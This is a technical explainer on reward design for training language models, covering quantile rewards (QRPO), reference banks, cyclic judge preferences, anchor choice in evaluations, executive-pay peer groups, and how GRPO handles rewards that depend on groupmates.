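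$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It equals the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the starting model's responses. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

If $Z(x)$ were known, the program could use the right-hand side to calculate how much more or less likely to make each response, without comparing it with others in its group. But $Z(x)$ is hard to estimate because rare high scores dominate the average. At $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's contribution to $Z(x)$ by about 22,000. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a usable estimate needs more than $10^{40}$ responses per prompt.

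Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It avoids the problem by subtracting one response's reward from the other's. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, just as a common shock does.

With quantile rewards, the program can compute the constant exactly, because the average of $e^{t/\beta}$ over an even spread from 0 to 1 is a simple integral:

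$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

This is the same for every prompt. Let $R_q$ be a response's quantile reward, and let $\ell_\theta$ be the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. QRPO trains the policy to make the following squared error small:

$$\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta - (R_q - \beta \log Z_q)\big)^2$$

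The policy and the starting model are the same at the start of training, so the term $\beta\,\ell_\theta$ is zero. A response therefore becomes more likely only if its quantile exceeds $\beta \log Z_q$, which is 0.77 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.95 at $\beta = 0.01$. QRPO at first pushes up only the top 23% of the starting model's responses at the larger $\beta$ and the top 5% at the smaller, while ranking within a group pushes up the top half.

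The formula also gives the ideal policy's win rate against the starting model, which is about $1-\beta$, or 90% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.02$. *InfAlign* (2024) proves more generally that, for rewards built on such quantiles, the ideal policy's win rate and its KL divergence from the starting model depend on neither the original scores nor the starting model. The same $\beta$ therefore allows a comparable amount of change on a chat task and a coding task, which isn't true of raw scores.

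### QRPO's results

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three other methods that can learn from a fixed dataset. DPO and SimPO learn from which response in a pair scored higher, and REBEL learns from the difference between the two scores. Each method had 225 training runs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two models trained on two chat datasets.

| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
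|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every row, but it never led SimPO by more than 2.8 points. The error bars cover repeated evaluation but not repeated training. QRPO had a larger lead over REBEL, the other method that uses the size of the scores. Part of that lead may come from tuning, because QRPO's three values of $\beta$ spanned a factor of ten, in a range that had worked on another chat dataset, while REBEL's spanned a factor of ten thousand.

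For Llama trained on UltraFeedback, correcting for length lowers QRPO's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8% but raises the other three methods' win rates, which suggests that QRPO's answers were unusually long.

On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO's solutions passed 32.7% of the test cases and DPO's passed 30.2%. The test set had only about 114 problems. On the validation set, which was the same size and was used to choose the models, the two methods were nearly equal, at 31.6% and 31.7%. The experiments didn't compare QRPO with GRPO, so they don't show whether a fixed reference set trains better models than ranking within a group.

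### One stored response can be enough

QRPO's results on Magpie-Air used one stored response per prompt, and those on UltraFeedback used three. With only one, the quantile reward is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the stored response and 0 otherwise. This weakens the argument that QRPO does well because it keeps information that preference pairs discard.

Comparing against one stored response works because the resulting reward is noisy but correct on average. If a response's true quantile is 0.8, it gets a reward of 1 in 80% of possible draws of the stored response and 0 in the rest. Training on many prompts averages out much of this noise.

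When the starting model had written the training responses, results improved steadily as the bank of stored responses grew, but one or three stored responses did nearly as well as many if a stronger model had written the training responses. Matrenok and colleagues explain that the stronger model's responses score near or above the top of the starting model's range, where the bank has few scores that could distinguish them.

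### A bank that directs effort to hard prompts

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same first author, uses a fixed bank of responses for another purpose. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model more reliable at what it could already do while narrowing the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. To counter this, the paper's method trains for the best of $k$ attempts instead of the average attempt. Other methods for this sample at least $k$ new responses per prompt at every step, but this one draws on 30 stored responses to each prompt instead.

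With right-or-wrong rewards, the program uses the bank to estimate the starting model's success rate and, from that, calculates the ideal policy's success rate $p^*$. It then multiplies the reward for a correct answer by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$. At $k = 4$, a correct answer is worth 0.5 on a prompt that the ideal policy solves half the time, but only 0.004 on one that it solves 90% of the time. Training therefore gives more weight to prompts that the policy still gets wrong.

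With graded rewards, such as the share of test cases passed, the program turns each score into a quantile $q$ and then into the reward

$$T(q) = \beta \log\left(C + \frac{G(q)^k}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $G(q)$ is the share of the ideal policy's responses at or below the starting model's quantile $q$, and the constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For $k$ above 1, the curve gets steeper towards the top, so an exceptional response gets a much higher reward than a good one. Because the starting quantiles are evenly spread on every prompt, one table of 31 values works for all prompts.

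The method worked as intended on new competition mathematics problems and hard programming problems. Training with $k = 1$ usually gave the largest gain on a single attempt, but training with larger $k$ did better when the models had many attempts. The evidence that $k$ allows fine control is weaker. On the hardest mathematics validation problems, one of the two models did slightly worse with $k = 4$ than with $k = 2$ at every number of attempts from 1 to 16.

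In the same test, the method came within half a point of PKPO when the number of attempts matched the $k$ used in training. PKPO needs at least $k$ new responses per prompt, and Matrenok, Menet and colleagues stress that their method needs fewer responses during training, 128,000 compared with PKPO's 256,000 at $k = 2$. Building the bank took another 225,000, so a single run at $k = 2$ generated more responses in total than PKPO. The saving comes from reusing the bank in other runs and from generating it all at once, which took half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for training.

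### What a small bank can't tell apart

If a response's true quantile is $q$, the estimate of $q$ from $M$ independent stored responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/M}$. The chance that the response beats all $M$ stored responses is $q^M$.

| True quantile | Standard error, bank of 10 | Beats all 10 (%) | Standard error, bank of 30 | Beats all 30 (%) | Standard error, bank of 100 | Beats all 100 (%) |
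|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 35 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 82 | 0.03 | 55 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 90 | 0.02 | 74 | 0.01 | 37 |

The standard error shrinks near the top because most of the estimates equal the maximum of 1, not because they become more useful. Once a policy beats each independent reference 98% of the time, at least 82% of its responses beat all ten and get the same reward. The share is 82% if all its responses have the same true quantile, and higher if the quantiles vary.

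This saturation can stop GRPO from learning from a group, because if all the responses beat the whole bank, every advantage is zero. Suppose the policy is the ideal one for $\beta = 0.02$, which also wins 98% of its comparisons. This would happen in about 59% of groups of eight with ten stored responses, and in about 23% with thirty.

Before saturation, the errors are less harmful than the table suggests, because responses in the same group are compared against the same bank. A higher score never gets a lower quantile, so the bank can tie two responses or distort the distance between them, but it can't reverse their order. With a bank of ten, responses with true quantiles of 0.50 and 0.60 have a 35% chance of having no stored score between them, in which case they tie.

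If a prompt's bank of comparison responses happens to be weak, all the responses being trained on for that prompt score too high. GRPO removes much of this error by subtracting the group's mean, but methods that learn from one response at a time, such as QRPO, don't. Longer training doesn't average out the remaining error. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues point out that reusing a bank repeats the same distortion at every update, whereas the noise from fresh comparisons would vary.

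Their steeper reward curve makes errors near the top distort the reward more. At $k = 4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, with a bank of 30, the reward's standard deviation is 2.6% of its range for a response at the median and 18.3% for one at the 0.9 quantile. The rewards are also too high on average, by 0.7% and 4.4% of the range respectively, because the curve magnifies overestimates more than underestimates.

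Ties cause a different problem, because both QRPO and the later method count a tie as a win. If every stored program for a hard problem fails all its tests, a new program that also fails them all gets a quantile of 1, the same as one that passes them all. Counting a tie as half a win would give the failing program 0.5 and the passing one 1. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of adjusted quantile, called a mid-CDF, to relate a policy's win rate to its average quantile.

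### Larger, stronger or newer banks

A larger bank gives finer distinctions without changing what the reward means, but the required size grows quickly as the policy improves. To keep the share of responses that beat the whole bank at 10%, the bank must hold 114 responses when the true quantile is 0.98 and 229 when it is 0.99.

The amount of computation depends on the judge. If a reward model scores each response separately, the program scores the bank once, and each new response needs only one more score. If the judge compares pairs, every new response needs a comparison with every stored one. For a group of eight new responses, a bank of 114 would take 912 comparisons, while RRC's eight anchors take 64.

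Stronger references leave more room for improvement, but the policy may lose to all of them early in training. A policy that beats each of ten references 2% of the time loses to all ten in 82% of cases, so most of its responses get a reward of 0. *Writing-RL* found that training became unstable under such conditions. Stronger references also invalidate QRPO's formula for $Z_q$, which requires the stored responses to come from the starting model. Mixing weak and strong references avoids both extremes but leaves fewer references at each level of strength.

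Refreshing the bank means replacing the stored responses with new ones from the current policy. Matrenok and colleagues recommend this when the policy has moved far beyond the starting model. A refresh spreads the rewards evenly again, so they can distinguish good responses from better ones. But it also changes the level of quality that a given reward stands for, so a reward of 0.7 before the refresh is not equivalent to 0.7 after it. The average reward might climb from 0.5 to 0.9 and then drop back to 0.5 at the refresh, although the policy is no worse. Refreshing at every step would bring back the main weakness of ranking within a group.

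Refreshing the bank also raises the limit on how far the policy can move. Matrenok and colleagues show that two rounds of training at $\beta = 0.1$ lead to the same ideal policy as one round at 0.05, but their proof assumes the reward stays the same, and refreshing the bank changes quantile rewards. One round at 0.05 can make a response at most about 20 times as likely as under the starting model, while two rounds at 0.1 with a refresh in between can make it 100 times as likely.

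The program can track progress by computing rewards with the new bank and measuring the policy against the old one. With stored scores, this takes no extra judge calls, because the program can compare each response's score with both banks. Eventually the policy beats everything in the old bank too, and the program has to link several banks by measuring each against the one before. If the judge compares pairs, this also assumes that a response that beats the second bank would beat the first by at least as much, which can be false when the judge's verdicts are non-transitive.

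## How much does the choice of peers change the ranking?

Suppose a judge compares responses A, B and C in pairs many times. A beats B in 60% of their comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. The program ranks all three by their win rate against one of them, the anchor, and counts the anchor's own win rate as 50%.

| Anchor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C (60%) | A (50%) | B (40%) |
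| B | A (60%) | B (50%) | C (40%) |
| C | B (60%) | C (50%) | A (40%) |

Each response ranks first with one anchor and last with another. Under ArenaRL's formula, C would get a reward of 1 if A is the anchor and 0 if B is. More judge calls don't help, because none of the three orders is the true one and extra calls only measure the same 60% more precisely.

### Where cycles come from

A judge that weighs several criteria can produce a cycle without making a mistake. Suppose the order from best to worst is ABC on accuracy, BCA on clarity and CAB on brevity. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applied this kind of majority vote to language models' test results, using measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and found widespread cycles.

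Pooling prompts has the same effect. For example, a judge might rank A, B and C consistently on each of 15 prompts, but in different orders: ABC, BCA and CAB on four prompts each, and CBA, BAC and ACB on one each. A then beats B on nine prompts, B beats C on nine and C beats A on nine, as in the opening example. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a mixture of coherent orderings like this may explain why models' choices look inconsistent. Pooling across prompts affects leaderboards more than training, because in training the responses in a group all answer the same prompt.

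The remaining source is chance. A judge that flips a coin for each of the three pairs produces a cycle 25% of the time. If each response has a single quality score and independent verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, chance cycles run in both directions equally often:

$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)$$

In the opening example, the left side is 21.6% and the right side is 6.4%. They add up to 28%, barely more than the 25% that coin flips would give, so the share of cyclic triples is a poor test of whether a cycle is genuine. A better test is to repeat the comparisons and see whether the cycles keep running in the same direction.

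This matters for any method that removes cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters cyclic verdicts out of training data on the assumption that most cycles are random errors, though it acknowledges that some preferences are genuinely cyclic.

### An experiment with twenty models

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers that 20 models gave to the instructions in AlpacaEval. The judges saw each pair twice in each order, and the verdict was the average probability of preferring one answer.

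They used two measures. One is the percentage of instructions on which the verdicts for three models violate transitivity. It is crude, because if the judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, it treats a 49% chance of A beating C the same as a 0% chance. The other measure therefore asks how far the probabilities are from consistent ones. If $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B, the Bradley-Terry model predicts

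$$\frac{\hat p_{AC}}{1-\hat p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} \cdot \frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$$

Xu and colleagues predict each pair from the other two in this way and average the distance between prediction and observation. They measure this distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when prediction and observation agree.

| Gaps between the three models | Violations, GPT-4-Turbo (%) | Average distance, GPT-4-Turbo | Violations, GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) |
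|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 3.98 | 0.112 | 21.37 |
| Large, small | 5.96 | 0.134 | 22.48 |
| Small, large | 3.98 | 0.122 | 22.86 |
| Small, small | 8.45 | 0.143 | 20.87 |

With GPT-4-Turbo, violations were about twice as common among three similar models as among three very different ones. Each row covers only one set of three models, but the same pattern appeared when Xu and colleagues plotted every possible set. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate hardly changed and was close to what coin flips would produce. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its preferences depended on which answer came first.

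Order effects don't explain all the cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo also produced them on instructions where reversing the order never changed its preference. Averaging over both orders reduced its violations by 17% to 44% compared with picking one order at random. Letting the judge declare ties made violations more common.

When the results were averaged over all the instructions, no three models formed a cycle, but there were milder inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 0.50, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus with a win rate of 0.68. Transitivity predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also score 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 0.72.

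That gap is weak evidence that the judge is inconsistent. With about 800 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. A consistent judge can also produce exactly these figures, for example by ranking GPT-4-Turbo (A), GPT-4o (B) and Claude 3 Opus (C) in the order ABC on 18% of instructions, ACB on 32%, BAC on 22% and BCA on 28%. The gap does show how a ranking can depend on the baseline, since the two GPT models tie against each other but have different win rates against Claude 3 Opus.

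Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models held the same place in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of places. Matching exact places is a strict measure, because when one model rises from tenth place to fifth, five others each drop by one.

### Newer judges

Both judges date from 2023, so these rates may not apply to current judges. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested four somewhat newer judges on 30 documents. The number of summaries per document was eight, the size of a typical training group. When the judges compared summaries for coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle.

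But eight summaries contain 56 triples, so a low rate per triple still affects many groups. Between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle when summaries were compared for coherence, and up to 67% did for fluency. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, more than coin flips would produce on average.

Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible. For one judge, the repaired ranking agreed with human raters on one more pair of systems than plain win rates did. For another judge it agreed on one fewer, and for the other two agreement was unchanged. Gupta and Kumar conclude that repair is not worthwhile. But they ranked eight systems over all 30 documents, whereas a training reward depends on the order within a single group, where one cycle has much more effect.

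Newer judges aren't always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how similar the texts are.

### Strong models make poor anchors

An anchor that is much too strong or too weak leaves most responses tied, as a saturated bank does, so it can distort a ranking even if the judge never produces a cycle.

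*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on a benchmark of 750 prompts. Five judges also made more than 866,000 comparisons covering every pair of models, which gave a full ranking to check the anchors against. The table shows four anchors with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. A result is informative if two models get different verdicts against the anchor on the same prompt. Agreement with human votes is given as Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

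| Anchor | Informative results (%) | Pairs in a different order from the full ranking (of 231) | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 61.1 | 6 | 0.486 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8 | 5 | 0.514 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model | 50.9 | 20 | 0.448 |
| o3, the strongest model | 45.5 | 21 | 0.324 |
| None (all pairs) | – | 0 | 0.495 |

The average anchor put about 5% of pairs in a different order. The strongest model was the worst anchor for all five judges, and with one judge it misplaced 17% of pairs. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. This matters in practice because benchmarks often use a strong model as the anchor.

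Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that it takes 617 informative results to detect a model that wins 55% of them. Getting that many takes about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the anchor and about 1,010 with the best anchor, which is still more than the benchmark has.

The same arithmetic applies to a training group. Suppose the judge's only output is whether a response beats the anchor. In a group of eight, an anchor that beats four responses and loses to four separates 16 of the 28 pairs, while one that beats seven and loses to one separates only seven. The anchor, like a stored bank, needs replacing as the policy improves.

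Don-Yehiya and colleagues also claim that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. This roughly holds, though the judge probably matters a little more. The standard deviation of agreement with human votes was 0.04 to 0.07 across the 22 anchors and 0.07 across the five judges. The gap between best and worst was 0.18 to 0.31 for anchors, depending on the judge, and 0.18 for judges on the full ranking. That comparison is less fair because the best and worst of 22 options will usually be further apart than the best and worst of five.

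### What the remedies assume

Using several anchors reduces the influence of any single one. In the opening example, averaging the results against A and B scores A at 55%, C at 50% and B at 45%, but adding C as a third anchor ties all three. Several anchors therefore help only if they represent the opponents that matter. Each one also requires another full set of comparisons.

A round-robin uses every model as an anchor. Xu and colleagues combined a round-robin with a fitted Bradley-Terry rating, which gives each model the score that best explains all its results. With a correction for length, their ranking disagreed with human votes on 13 of 190 pairs of models, down from 17.

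The benefit appears smaller in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data. For all five judges, the full ranking agreed with human votes about as well as the average single-anchor ranking, with differences between −0.01 and +0.015, but it took more than ten times as many judge calls because it compared all pairs. Comparing all pairs mainly protects against a bad anchor. The engineer can avoid most bad anchors with fewer judge calls by running a small trial, since ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative ones.

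In a complete round-robin with equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry rating always puts the models in the same order as their win rates. It can change the order only when some pairs are compared more often than others or not at all. When pairs are missing, it predicts their results by assuming that one number per model explains every result. In the opening example, if the judge had compared only A with B and B with C, the rating would predict that A beats C 69% of the time, but A actually loses to C 60% of the time.

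*Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Elo, a closely related rating system best known from chess, has the same limitation. Xu and colleagues match each new model with opponents near its estimated rating, so adding one to a pool of 20 takes five matches instead of 19. The rankings were almost as good, but this method relies on the same assumption.

### Near-duplicate peers

A round-robin weights every peer equally, so adding copies of one peer increases that peer's influence on the ranking. The table shows the opening example with copies of C added.

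| Comparison set | A's win rate (%) | B's win rate (%) | C's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A, B and two copies of C | 47 | 53 | 50 |
| A, B and six copies of C | 43 | 57 | 50 |

B gains and A loses because B usually beats C and A usually doesn't. Fitting a Bradley-Terry rating doesn't help, because it gives the same order as these win rates. If a single score per response explained every result, adding copies would change the win rates but not the order.

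Responses in the same group are especially likely to resemble one another because they come from the same policy. If six of eight take the same approach, the ranking mostly measures how well the other two do against it.

In simulations, *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight near-copies to a pool of eight agents, and the errors in ranking the original eight generally increased. Giving similar comparisons less weight could correct for this, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) does so with a modified Bradley-Terry fit.

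Duplicate prompts can also distort a ranking. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) ranked 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. By the time they had added 250 copies, Gemini's Elo rank had fallen well below first.

Their alternative treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks prompts that separate the models and two others pick models, each trying to win. A model's rating depends on how well it does against the choices the players settle on. A copied prompt gives the first player no new option, so the original and its copies share one weight. Gemini stayed in first place even with 500 added prompts.

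A drawback of this protection is that repetition can carry information. If half of a model's users ask for help with code, hundreds of similar coding prompts reflect real demand. The method also needs results for every pair on every prompt, which requires many comparisons.

### Whom companies choose as peers

Many companies tie executive pay to relative total shareholder return, which compares the company's share-price gains and dividends with those of peer companies. The people who choose the peers may benefit from the choice.

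Ma, Shin and Wang (2019), in *rTSR*, found that 60% of the companies using this measure picked specific peers and 40% picked a stock index. Both choices removed a significant amount of shared noise, but an index left considerably more than specific peers did. Bizjak, Kalpathy and colleagues (2022), in *Selection of Peer Firms in Relative Performance Evaluation (RPE) Awards*, estimate that companies could have saved about $118,000 per award, while keeping incentives similar, by choosing product-market competitors instead of an index.

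Ma and colleagues attribute the use of indexes to weaker corporate governance and the habits of the consultants who design pay plans. Companies that used an index also earned lower returns on their assets, even after allowing for governance and the noise in the benchmark. Other differences between the companies could explain this association.

An index might be the best choice for a company with no close peers. Checking this requires knowing which peers the company could have chosen. Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans (2021), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Peer Group Opportunity Set*, built these alternative peer groups with an algorithm that selects the set of companies whose past returns moved most closely with the company's own. They tested each set on the following 36 months.

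| Companies | Peers | Share of later returns explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their own peers | Actual | 54.1 |
| Chose their own peers | Constructed | 50.0 |
| Did not use relative pay | Constructed | 36.2 |

Companies that chose their own peers did slightly better than the algorithm, which suggests that most of them were trying to filter out shared shocks. Bloomfield and colleagues also found that companies using an index were less likely to have effective peers available. This is a more innocent explanation for using an index than weak governance, but it conflicts with Ma and colleagues' finding that these companies had as much to gain from a more precise benchmark as the others.

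Some companies' choices of peers look self-serving. Peers that filtered out shocks poorly also tended to be easier to beat in later years. This pattern was strongest where governance was weak, so executives there may have been earning performance pay for beating an easy benchmark.

### Who picks the comparison set in training

The pay studies suggest checking whether the comparison set in training is affected by the same shocks as the policy, as well as how strong it is. Groupmates answer the same prompt with the same tools, usually on the same day. Stored responses answer the same prompt, but a later failure of the search tool doesn't affect them. They can therefore be good references for quality but poor at filtering out shocks, including when the program turns their scores into quantile rewards.

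The engineer who picks stored references has little reason to choose ones that are easy to beat, because a policy that beats them all stops learning. But when the win rate is also the published result, a developer can make a model look better by choosing a favourable opponent, much as a board can make its company look better by choosing weak peers.

Liu and colleagues found that the three top models' ratings benefited most from comparisons with other models from the same company. They speculate that developers may decide which models to release partly by comparing them with the company's own earlier or smaller models. Gemini, one of the three, was also the judge, so favouritism towards its own family could explain part of its result. Reporting win rates against several anchors from different developers would make a favourable choice of anchor easier to spot.

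When the program ranks responses in the same group against each other, the policy generates all the responses being compared. A single response gets a higher reward when the others in its group are weak, just as an executive gains from weak peers. But the group's average reward is fixed, so the policy can't increase its overall reward by writing worse responses.

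## What does a model learn when its reward depends on its groupmates?

No update can raise a group's average win rate above one half, yet policies trained on win rates improve on outside tests, so the updates must follow something other than the group's average reward. In a recent preprint, Gao and colleagues work out what the updates follow under win rates, diversity bonuses and other rewards that depend on the group.

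### Own value and externality

Suppose the policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt independently. Changing one response can still change the rewards of the others. If a response wins more comparisons, its groupmates win fewer. If the program rewards responses for differing from one another, an unusual response raises its groupmates' rewards as well as its own.

Two quantities keep these effects apart. The own value of a response $y$ is the reward it can expect for itself, averaged over the groupmates it might have. Its externality is the total reward its $K-1$ groupmates can expect when $y$ is in the group:

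$$\mathrm{own}(y) = \mathbb{E}[r_1 \mid y_1 = y], \qquad \mathrm{ext}(y) = \sum_{j=2}^{K} \mathbb{E}[r_j \mid y_1 = y]$$

With an absolute reward, the groupmates' rewards don't depend on $y$, so the externality is the same number for every response.

### From rewards to the average update

Let $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ be the change in the parameters that makes $y$ more likely. For each response, the program multiplies $s(y_k)$ by its advantage, then adds up the results. We can derive the average of this sum in four steps.

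1. Averaged over the policy's own responses, $s(y)$ is zero. Probabilities always add up to 1, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely.
2. If the program multiplies $s(y_k)$ by a number that doesn't depend on $y_k$, the product therefore averages to zero.
3. If it multiplies $s(y_k)$ by the response's own reward $r_k$, the average is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{own}(y)\,s(y)]$, because $\mathrm{own}(y)$ is what $r_k$ comes to on average for a given $y$.
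4. If it multiplies $s(y_k)$ by the sum of the groupmates' rewards, the average is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ext}(y)\,s(y)]$ for the same reason.

The true gradient is the direction that raises the group's expected average reward fastest. A response affects all $K$ rewards, so the true gradient multiplies $s(y_k)$ by their total, which gives own value plus externality. A program without a group baseline multiplies by $r_k$ alone, which gives only the own value. GRPO subtracts the group's mean $\bar r$, and a little algebra shows what this does:

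$$r_k - \bar r = \frac{K-1}{K}\Big(r_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r_j\Big)$$

The first term in the bracket gives the own value, and the second subtracts the externality divided by $K-1$. All three updates therefore have the same form, apart from a positive factor that only changes the step size:

$$g_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{own}(y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y))\,s(y)\big]$$

| Update | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ in a group of two | $\alpha$ in a group of eight |
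|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient of the group's average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No group baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | $-1/(K-1)$ | −1 | −0.14 |

With an absolute reward, the externality is constant, so by step 2 it drops out and all three updates point the same way. This is the classical argument for subtracting the mean. When the externality varies between responses, GRPO gives it the wrong sign and credits a response for lowering its groupmates' rewards. Gao and colleagues call this a tournament because each response earns its reward minus its groupmates' average, and these differences always sum to zero. They compare it with the contests for pay that Lazear and Rosen studied.

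The identity describes GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, since the version with the division has no such simple formula. It also requires the groupmates to be independent samples from the same policy and the reward to treat them alike. ArenaRL's seeded tournament doesn't quite meet these conditions, because its anchor isn't a random sample.

### Why win rates still move the policy

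The $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons in a group produce one win each, and each win adds $1/(K-1)$ to a win rate. The win rates therefore always add up to $K/2$, and

$$\mathrm{own}(y) + \mathrm{ext}(y) = \frac{K}{2}$$

for every response. The true gradient multiplies $s(y)$ by this constant, so it is exactly zero.

GRPO produces a nonzero update. Suppose one response in a group of eight has an expected win rate of 0.7. The other seven then have expected win rates that total 3.3, an average of 0.47, and GRPO credits the response with the difference of 0.23. A response with an expected win rate of 0.5 gets no credit, and one with 0.3 gets −0.23.

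Subtracting the mean does no harm with win rates, though, because their mean never changes. It follows from step 2 that GRPO makes the same update on average as a program without a group baseline. The baseline matters only when the program adds an absolute reward to the win rate. GRPO then gives the win rate $K/(K-1)$ times its intended weight relative to the absolute reward, or 8/7 in a group of eight. Gao and colleagues therefore class the win rates in Wang and colleagues' Pref-GRPO as harmless on their own, but they base this on the algebra and trained no model on win rates.

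When a model's reward depends on how a response compares with its groupmates, the response's value is its chance of beating a random response from the current policy. Responses that win more than half the time become more likely, so the next round of opponents is harder to beat. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method based on this principle before GRPO appeared, and describes the win rate as a reward model that changes with the policy.

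### Where training ends up if preferences are transitive

Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 69%, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the other two. The table gives each response's win rate against the policy as A becomes more common.

| Policy's probabilities for A, B and C (%) | A's win rate (%) | B's win rate (%) | C's win rate (%) | Average over the policy (%) |
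|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | 59.7 | 50.0 | 40.3 | 50 |
| 80, 15, 5 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 33.1 | 50 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 30.8 | 50 |

At first, training makes A more likely and C less likely, and leaves B's probability unchanged. Later it makes B less likely too, although B's text is the same as before. The process stops when the policy always gives A, because every opponent is then another copy of A. The policy's average reward stays at one half throughout, even though the policy improves at every step.

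This endpoint is an equilibrium, meaning that no other response would win more than half its comparisons against the policy. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a single response forms an equilibrium exactly when it beats every other response, and that no other equilibrium then exists. Swamy and colleagues add that if one reward function explains all the preferences, the equilibrium is the best policy for that reward. So with transitive preferences, the moving standard leads to the same policy as an accurate absolute reward would.

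The equilibrium doesn't depend on the win margin. Even if the judge prefers A to every other response in just 51% of comparisons, the policy at equilibrium gives only A, though training takes longer to get there. In practice, GRPO's penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model keeps the policy from reaching that point, and keeps it farther away when the margins are small.

### Where it ends up if they form a cycle

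Now return to the 60% cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

| Policy's probabilities for A, B and C (%) | A's win rate (%) | B's win rate (%) | C's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 50 | 46 | 54 |
| 20, 20, 60 | 46 | 54 | 50 |
| 20, 60, 20 | 54 | 50 | 46 |

The equilibrium is the equal mixture in the first row, against which no response wins more than half the time. Game theorists call such a mixture a von Neumann winner or a maximal lottery. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) points out that one always exists, whatever the preferences. It is also a reasonable answer to a cycle, since no single response deserves to win.

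Training doesn't necessarily find the equal mixture. When the policy mostly gives A, C has the highest win rate and becomes more common. When C is common, B rises, and when B is common, A rises again. For a simple policy with one adjustable number $\theta$ per response, the sum of $e^{-\theta}$ over the three responses stays constant if the training steps are very small. This sum is lowest at the equal mixture, so a policy that starts elsewhere circles the mixture without getting closer.

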